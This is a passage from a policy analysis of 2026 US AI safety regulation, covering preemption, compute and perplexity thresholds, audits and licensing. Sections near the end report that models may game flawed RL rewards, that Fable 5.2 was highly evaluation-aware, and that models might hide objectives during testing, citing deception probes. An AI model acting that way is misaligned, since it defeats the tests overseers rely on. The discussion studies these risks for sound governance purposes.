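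The baseline for a licensing bill therefore depends partly on what happens in court and in Congress. If judges reject the directive's legal basis, a licensing law would give the government a power it lacks. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved in January to cover foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, licensing would add less.

It would still add something, because American users lost access to Fable only as a side effect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order while still serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

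A licensing regulator would examine models before release. The directive came three days after release and depended on the government learning of one company's research. Other agencies did not review it, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). If existing powers would stop three of every ten dangerous releases and licensing would stop eight, the licensing law should get credit for only the additional five.

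The directive needs its own baseline. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every one could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, anyone who wanted to use the technique had other tools throughout the 18 days, and withdrawing Fable prevented very little harm of this kind. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the flaw as far more serious than Anthropic did. But testing what people could do without Fable is the right way to settle the question.

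The episode also changed the baseline for later models. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Because Anthropic has already promised this early access, an assessment of a future licensing law could credit the law only with making the access compulsory and extending it to other companies.

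The voluntary early-access scheme that President Trump ordered on 2 June also belongs in the baseline. The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and decide which models were advanced enough to be covered, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version of the order, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). For a developer that already takes part, licensing would add little information about cyber risks. Its main effects would be on developers that refuse to take part, on biological and other risks outside the cyber tests, and on cases where the government finds a danger but the company still wants to release the model.

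### The White House deadline for auditors

Six companies have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them as SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreement began on 29 September, when President Trump met technology executives and their companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House's Super Intelligence (SI) Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, later settled the dates with the companies.

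By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance. The audits have no completion deadline.

The deadline depends on the companies' consent. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the September agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that misses the date risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. That displeasure could be a real risk, since the same administration took Fable off the market in an afternoon, but the risk depends on who is in office and how much they care about audits.

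A law that only required developers to hire an auditor would therefore change little for these six companies in early 2027. It would add more if it set a deadline for the audit, protected the auditor's independence or required developers to correct problems the auditor found. A law could also cover companies that have not signed and keep the duty in place even if the White House lost interest.

### Preemption as a sum

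The Great American AI Act draft would add federal duties and, for three years, block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Its net effect is what it adds minus what it removes. Duties that would exist both with and without the draft cancel out, so requiring a safety framework from a company that California already requires to have one does not count as an effect of the draft.

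The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The table sets out the main differences.

| | State law without the draft | Under the draft | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety frameworks** | Large developers publish and follow one | The same, with power to set minimum quality | Gain if officials use the power |
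| **Audits** | Yearly in Illinois from 2028, with no licensing of auditors | Every six months, by licensed auditors | Gain |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Within 15 days | Loss of speed |
| **Training data** | Public summaries in California | No such duty for most developers | Loss |
| **Future state laws on development** | States may pass them | Blocked for three years | Loss of unknown size |

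The draft's effect also depends on timing. It gives large developers a year to hire their first licensed auditor. Had Congress enacted it on 1 January 2027, that deadline would have fallen on the day Illinois's audit duty begins. Audits would have been better and more frequent, but they would not have started earlier. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that CAISI's powers would also end after three years.

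Bullock argues that the gains from better audits are large. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He expects auditors to compete by giving developers the least trouble. CAISI could counter this with rules on conflicts of interest. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, compared with its current funding of $15 million a year, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

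Bullock still thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because of the last row of the table. He expects AI's risks to become harder to deny, and states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. State laws have so far been much easier to pass than federal ones. If Congress blocks state laws, it might lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate for later models.

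He also thinks the draft would remove more existing law than its sponsors suggest. Trahan's office names California's training data law and part of its watermarking law, as well as the three frontier laws that it describes as "federalized". Bullock expects courts to ask whether a state law regulates development in practice, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court took this approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, when it held that federal law displaced a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state child-safety law for chatbots could be displaced if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

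The sponsors give several reasons for a single standard. Obernolte wants a clear federal framework that promotes innovation. Trahan's office argues that the federal government can implement these duties better, and that state attorneys general would help enforce them, so a passive administration could not stop enforcement on its own. The draft would also spare startups and open-source developers from California's training data rule, which applies to developers of any size.

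A single federal standard saves companies little while the three state frontier laws are nearly identical. If states began passing different and more demanding laws, preempting them would save companies more but also remove more protection. The arguments for and against preemption therefore depend on the same forecast of state legislation, and anyone who warns of an unmanageable patchwork of state laws is also predicting that preemption would remove a lot of protection.

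Whether the draft does more good than harm can depend on how likely it is to prevent a stronger state law. Suppose the draft's federal additions are worth 10 units of risk reduction, the existing state provisions it removes are worth 2, and a stronger state law would be worth 20. The additions outweigh the removed provisions by 8 units, which is 40 percent of 20, so the draft does more good than harm only if the chance of losing the stronger law is below 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who supports or opposes the draft needs some view of each.

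The three-year limit partly addresses Bullock's fear of a lasting freeze. Congress has also shown little support for preemption alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. But CAISI's powers would expire after the same three years, so a future Congress that wanted to keep the audits might have to extend the preemption in exchange.

The baseline has changed since Bullock wrote. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If that reporting makes the centre less independent, its power to license auditors is worth less than it seemed in June, unless a revised bill protects the centre from political direction.

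Bullock expects that, without legislation, the executive branch will keep handling serious risks case by case, as it did with Fable. He would accept a federal law that replaced only the state rules it duplicated. A bill can be better than no bill and still be worse than the one Congress would otherwise pass. The federal proposals of December 2026, which leave stronger state laws in force, make the kind of law he would accept more realistic than it was in June.

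### When codifying current practice has an effect

A law that codifies what companies already do still changes something if the companies would otherwise have weakened the practice. Critics often object that such modest laws change nothing, which is true almost by definition if the baseline is fixed at current practice rather than allowed to move over time.

Suppose every leading developer gives outside testers two weeks with a new model before release. A law that requires two weeks has no visible effect on the day it starts. A year later, one developer is losing customers to a rival and would like to cut the period to three days. The law prevents this, and it also prevents the other developers from cutting theirs in response. Someone who compared only the testing periods before and after the law would see two weeks both times and might wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing.

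There is some reason to expect this kind of pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments, and that several judge their own risks relative to those of competitors. If one such company lowers its safeguards, the others can cite this as a reason to lower theirs.

The argument works only if the law holds companies to the practice they would otherwise have weakened. Under California's law, a company that had promised two weeks of testing could revise its framework to promise three days, publish the change and comply with the new version. The public could see the change, but the law wouldn't prevent it. The draft Great American AI Act could do more, because it would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks.

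Companies might also have improved the practice without a law. In that case, codifying it has little effect, and could do harm if companies treat the legal minimum as sufficient. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to preemption on related grounds, arguing that it turns the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

The cost of a practice helps predict whether a company would have kept it without the policy. A company has little reason to drop a measure that is cheap or that its customers demand, such as protecting its model weights from thieves. It is more likely to drop outside testing that delays a release, or an auditor who might recommend withdrawing a profitable model. The White House agreement will provide some evidence during 2027, before Illinois's audit duty begins. If the six companies' auditors get full access and complete rigorous reports,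 the Illinois law will change less for those companies. If the companies hire auditors in December and then give them little to do, a legal duty could change much more.

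## Coverage: which developers and models a rule reaches

A safety rule, however strict, has no direct effect on models it doesn't cover. Coverage depends on the trigger, the measurable condition that brings a developer or model under the rule. SB 53's trigger is 10^26 operations of training compute. A developer whose models all fall below that threshold has no duties as a frontier developer, even if one of its models could help someone build a biological weapon.

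A trigger can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and a trigger catches four of the dangerous models and six harmless ones. A lower threshold might catch the fifth dangerous model along with 15 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the rule requires of developers. If they must write a report that costs $100,000 for each covered model, the 16 extra reports cost $1.6 million, which is cheap if the fifth dangerous model could kill thousands of people. If they must wait six months for a licence, the lower threshold also delays 15 more harmless models.

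An analyst can't say whether a threshold is too low without knowing which duties it triggers. California may soon have to reconsider its own threshold, which was chosen for a law about publishing documents and may not suit heavier duties. The state released next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

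### Compute, revenue, tests and designation

Most proposals use one or more of four triggers, which tend to make different mistakes.

| Trigger | Example | Harmless models it may catch | Dangerous models it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | 10^26 operations in SB 53, 10^25 in the EU AI Act | Large models with weak abilities | Efficient models, and small models that learned from large ones |
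| **Revenue** | More than $500 million a year in SB 53 | Safe models from rich companies | Models from a well-funded company that sells nothing yet |
| **Tested capability** | A score on a test of cyberattack skills | Models that do better on the test than in practice | Models with abilities that nobody tested |
| **Official designation** | A European Commission decision about a particular model | Models that officials misjudge | Models that officials don't know about |

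Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply with a rule, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025, amendments added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million. Under that law, a startup that had raised $5 billion from investors but had no customers would have to report incidents if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It wouldn't need a safety framework, even if its model were as capable as those of its largest rival.

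Tested capability is closest to what the public cares about. Its main drawback is that nobody can test a model until at least part of its training is over, and by then a thief could steal it or its developer could be using it internally. The result also depends on the tester's skill. A model that fails a hacking test may pass it days later if someone gives it better tools.

The EU AI Act combines a compute threshold with designation by the Commission. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. In principle, officials can therefore exempt models the threshold wrongly includes and add ones it misses, but they need the staff and information to identify them.

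A law's coverage also depends on how it combines its triggers. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. Suppose each of two triggers would miss 20 percent of dangerous models, and the misses are independent. A rule that requires both triggers would miss 36 percent, while a rule that requires either one would miss only 4 percent but cover many more harmless models. In practice the misses overlap, because the companies with the most revenue also tend to train the largest models, so the gap is smaller.

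### How to count the operations

A common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments it learns from). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

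Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than California's threshold. With 16 trillion tokens it would take 9.6 × 10^25, slightly less than the threshold. Many recent models have a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of parameters used per token. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below California's threshold and just above the European one.

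This formula covers only the main training run, so a developer has to add the later training that California also counts. The state's definition refers to "integer or floating-point operations", as the National Law Review notes, without distinguishing levels of numerical precision. Chips perform low-precision operations much faster, so two developers could run the same number of chips for the same three months and end up on opposite sides of the threshold because one used lower precision.

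### The case for compute as a first filter

California law includes criteria for a good coverage rule. The Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider. Developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them. It should be simple to determine who is covered, and people other than the developer should be able to verify the result.

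A compute threshold is simple and gives developers advance notice. A developer chooses the size of its model and training data before training starts, so its lawyers can work out by multiplication, months ahead, whether the rule will apply, which they could not do with any capability test. Training above 10^26 operations is also expensive enough that the threshold leaves out universities, hospitals and nearly all startups.

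Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argued for similar reasons that governments should use compute as an initial filter. Compute would identify models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence, such as capability tests, would then determine what the developer had to do. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited coverage, but says the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

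Critics object that these laws use the size of a training run to measure potential harm, although the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes over time. Much of what a model can do depends on the quality of its data, its training methods and the tools its users connect to it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 does address potential future risks from smaller systems, but its main duties still depend on the compute threshold.

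Given this objection, the argument for a filter holds only if the filter is wide enough. Only models above the threshold go on to the capability test, so although the test can exempt harmless models, it can't catch a dangerous one that the filter missed.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

As computing power becomes cheaper and more plentiful, more models cross any fixed threshold. The law firm Orrick warned of this soon after SB 53 passed, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. For a moving threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year.

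Better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r every year, it will take C₀ ÷ r^t operations after t years. With r = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A threshold of 10^26 that was just low enough to cover the first dangerous model would by then be nine times too high to cover an equally dangerous one.

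The threefold rate is an assumption, and current estimates are rough. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), estimates that training methods that became available during 2026 bring about a threefold gain. He reasons that if Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10^26. Both numbers are an outsider's guesses. If the rate were tenfold a year instead of threefold, the capability in the example would take 10^24 operations after two years, which is below the European threshold as well.

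Because of these two trends, a threshold of 10^26 operations could cover dozens of ordinary commercial AI models in 2028 and still miss a more dangerous one that an efficient developer trained with less compute.

### The Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer, including some that had advanced the state of the art. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the disclosure. According to backslashN, McCandlish's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run.

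SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, because one such model makes its developer a frontier developer. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable probably exceeded it. But the law requires a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold, so Anthropic could release a leading model below it without one. A company that never crossed the threshold would have no frontier duties. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26.

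The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Nesov estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 low-precision operations, then lowered the estimate after McCandlish's post. If a careful observer's estimate can be off severalfold, a regulator would need the developer's own records to settle a dispute about coverage.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. That would cover most of the models that matter now, and a revenue test would exempt small companies. But efficiency triples every year, so a given capability takes a tenth of the compute after about two years and one month, and lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again around the end of 2028.

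Three other developments have weakened the link between training compute and danger. The best known is reasoning at run time, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. A user can get better results from the same model by paying for more computing, none of which counts as training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were relying on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable models just as companies were turning to other methods. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, supports the warning. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and the top score on that index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning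 models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived.

OpenAI's pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, although Caputo had also reported growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. So scale still matters, but it is one of several ways to make a model more capable.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. California's definition doesn't mention the computing used to generate those answers, so a distilled model could stay far below the threshold of 10^26 operations even though it depended on a model above it.

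Models used only inside a company are a problem mainly for rules triggered by release. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest model was one it used only internally. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. The California Legislature's *SB 53* handles such models better because its trigger is training, and it requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A law that requires approval for release, like the proposed MONITOR Act, would not cover such a model.

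Run-time reasoning also complicates capability tests, because a score depends on how much computing the tester allows. But a tester can still observe the extra ability, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure for deciding when developers should slow down. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. On 30 November, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, built on the idea by calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

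Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always narrowed the next token down to two equally likely candidates would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss.

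*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own figures, which Pachocki published. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November.

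Perplexity has advantages over compute as a measure. It reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which a count of operations misses. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, it doesn't reach a maximum, and a developer can measure it before the reinforcement learning stage, when a model learns to act. A researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

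OpenAI's proposal to limit how smart AI can get is incomplete as a policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman wrote only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

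Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own data and agreed that developers must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 reports from his article, show how much this measure leaves out. The capability score is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, and losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

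| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have wrongly blocked GPT-4.5 and wrongly allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable.

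In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the result carries over to the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, because companies under such a limit would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover, which would make the slowdown smaller. Halving the pace would still be a large effect for a safety policy.

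Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the measure. They could change how they finish pretraining, add other training objectives or use a test format that doesn't suit the model, without making the finished product worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that gave the letter Z no chance of appearing would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. Customers don't choose models for their low perplexity, so a developer loses almost nothing by making it look bad. To lower its score on a broad capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

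That contrast is weaker for models a company keeps to itself. Customers never see them, so the company could understate their abilities without losing sales. Kaplan's own plan relies on embedded evaluators to test such models. These are outsiders with access much like an employee's.

He also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to raise its score in unwanted ways. Among Anthropic's latest models, the larger ones behaved better in its automated audits, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower means less misaligned behaviour).

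The evidence for this important claim is thin. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it thought it was being tested. There is also a risk on the other side, since OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that companies use as monitors to improve too.

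His objection about reinforcement learning rules out perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants the share of model development done by AI to get as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Officials would face the same choice of measures if Congress passed the SAFE Act, which includes a power to limit the growth of capabilities.

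### What happens to a rule tied to a proxy

Lawmakers use training compute and perplexity as proxies for danger because danger is hard to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Developers had commercial reasons to train good models with less compute, so leading Claude models could have ended up below 10^26 operations even if SB 53 had never existed.

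It is hard to tell when a company is evading a compute threshold. A company that redesigns its training to stay at 9 × 10^25 operations may be avoiding the law or saving money, and its records would look much the same either way. Revenue is a more reliable proxy in this respect, because few companies would give up hundreds of millions of dollars to escape a duty to publish, but it is less closely related to danger. An analyst should therefore ask how much it would cost a developer to change the number without changing the risk. Changing perplexity would cost almost nothing, and lowering training compute may even be profitable.

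Since any proxy will drift, a law's procedure for updating its trigger can matter more than the original number. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to the California Assembly's analysis of later amendments, legislators removed this power and had the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations instead. The department can now report that 10^26 is too high, but the threshold stays the same until the legislature passes another law. If efficiency triples every year, then after each year of delay a developer needs only a third as much computing power to build the same capability.

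## Regulatory duties: disclosure, audits and licences, and what the first laws have changed

AI safety laws and bills place three main duties on developers. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information, an audit duty requires it to let an outsider check its work, and a licensing duty requires it to get permission before it acts. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, Illinois adds a yearly audit, and the MONITOR Act would add a federal licence.

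### Disclosure needs a reader who can act

A disclosure duty reduces risk indirectly. A developer fixes problems in advance if it expects readers to find them in what it publishes and respond in ways that lose it money or restrict what it can do. Suppose a company publishes a test in which one attack in five gets past its model's safeguards. The company has a reason to improve the safeguards if a hospital chain reads the result and buys from a rival, but much less of one if the only readers are researchers who write critical blog posts.

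When disclosure fails, it is usually because its readers don't act on it. Few customers can judge a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens, and those who can judge it have little reason to act on the result. A bank cares whether a model leaks the bank's data, but an engineered epidemic would mostly harm people who never bought the model. For catastrophic risks, the most important reader is therefore a government with technical staff and the legal power to respond.

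An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggests that SB 53's bigger effect may be cultural. If investors and corporate buyers come to expect transparency reports and risk assessments, startups may adopt them to win funding and contracts, even without any action by a regulator. But buyers can check that a report exists much more easily than they can check whether it is any good.

Under SB 53, safety frameworks and reports on new models are public. However, according to the California Legislature, the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, or employees' whistleblower reports. There are good reasons for this, since details of a security flaw could help attackers and companies may report more candidly in private. But officials are then the only readers who can act on the most alarming information, and outsiders can't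 tell how many incidents developers have reported until the first anonymised summary appears in 2027.

Disclosure can fail even earlier if the developer decides it has nothing to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by LawAI, the research institute where Bullock works, describes two events from 2026. OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this. The European definition of a "serious incident" centres on harm that has occurred, so a break-in by an AI agent might not qualify if it did little damage, even though a regulator would want to know about it.

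### Audits need independence and a consequence

An auditor can look at a developer's test records, question its staff and try the model, rather than rely on what the developer chose to publish. An audit can reduce a risk only if the auditor is willing to report bad news and someone makes the developer respond to it.

The Illinois law is weak on both points. The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock points out that the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and auditors to have "demonstrated competence". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but nobody has yet established them for frontier AI. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a newspaper column reprinted in the accounting magazine CPA Practice Advisor, argues that the profession the law describes does not exist.

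The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Companies pay those firms too, so an audit can be worth something even when the audited company pays for it. But financial auditors need licences and follow detailed standards, and they can lose their licences or have to pay large damages. Even with these safeguards, Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

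AI auditors will also have fewer clients than accounting firms, which can survive losing one company out of hundreds. If only six developers need a frontier AI audit, an auditor that offends one of them loses a sixth of its market. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Bullock believes that under the Illinois law, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after an accident will eventually discourage companies from hiring an auditor who approves everything. He attributes this to the limited capacity of state governments, not to how the law was drafted.

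Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis from July, describes how the law would work. A new state commission would write two kinds of standard, a minimum one for checking that an AI system complies with state law and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. The state could designate the most capable auditors as independent verification organisations, qualified to apply the advanced standard. It could also suspend auditors for conflicts of interest or misleading reports. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

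Under the July version of the bill, failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable. The committee also noted that California had never required independent AI audits. Legislators amended the bill three times in August, so some details may have changed, but its main purpose is to create a supply of qualified auditors. California does not yet require frontier developers to use them, whereas Illinois will require audits before it has enough people who can reliably do them.

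In June 2026, Anthropic proposed using publicity to give audits consequences. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read the developer's unredacted risk report and test its most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of the risk. A public disagreement would be harder to ignore than a private memo, but it wouldn't stop a release. Like a disclosure law, the review would depend on readers with the power to act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that quotes the proposal, treats the independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop as separate gaps in regulation, and a country could close either one without the other.

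### Licences need tests that detect danger

Licensing depends much less on people reading disclosures or on fines. A developer has to persuade the regulator before releasing a model, and the regulator can easily notice an unlicensed product that millions of people are using. The difficulty is deciding which models to approve.

Anthropic's position has changed with the technology. In 2024 the company supported outside testing but said it wasn't obvious which standards would be appropriate. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the committee's analysis. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would block or reverse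 the release of models that failed.

The comparison with aircraft is helpful up to a point. Engineers know a great deal about how wings fail, and a wing behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, but some AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

Suppose a regulator examines 40 models in a year, five of them dangerous. Its tests fail 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. On average it will block four dangerous models and three or four harmless ones, and approve one dangerous model. That may be much better than releasing all five dangerous models. But government approval may lead customers to take fewer precautions with the fifth, which would offset some of the benefit.

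Tests work better for some dangers than for others. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) distinguish claims that a model has an ability from claims that it lacks a hidden objective. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, the test has shown that it can. But no amount of good behaviour can establish that a model lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one.

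Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. One technique is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In an experiment they cite, probes caught between 95 and 99 percent of deceptive answers and raised a false alarm on 1 percent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if deceptive answers are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag nearly all of them along with about 10,000 honest answers, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real. A tester could raise that share by using scenarios that tempt a model to deceive.

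The probes also required access to the model's weights and internal activity, which independent evaluators do not have under current laws. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. A licensing law passed now would therefore be better at blocking models that can visibly help with a cyberattack or a weapon than models that might turn against their operators. It would need to give examiners access to the models' internals to have much chance of blocking the second kind.

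### What a fine is worth to a $50 billion company

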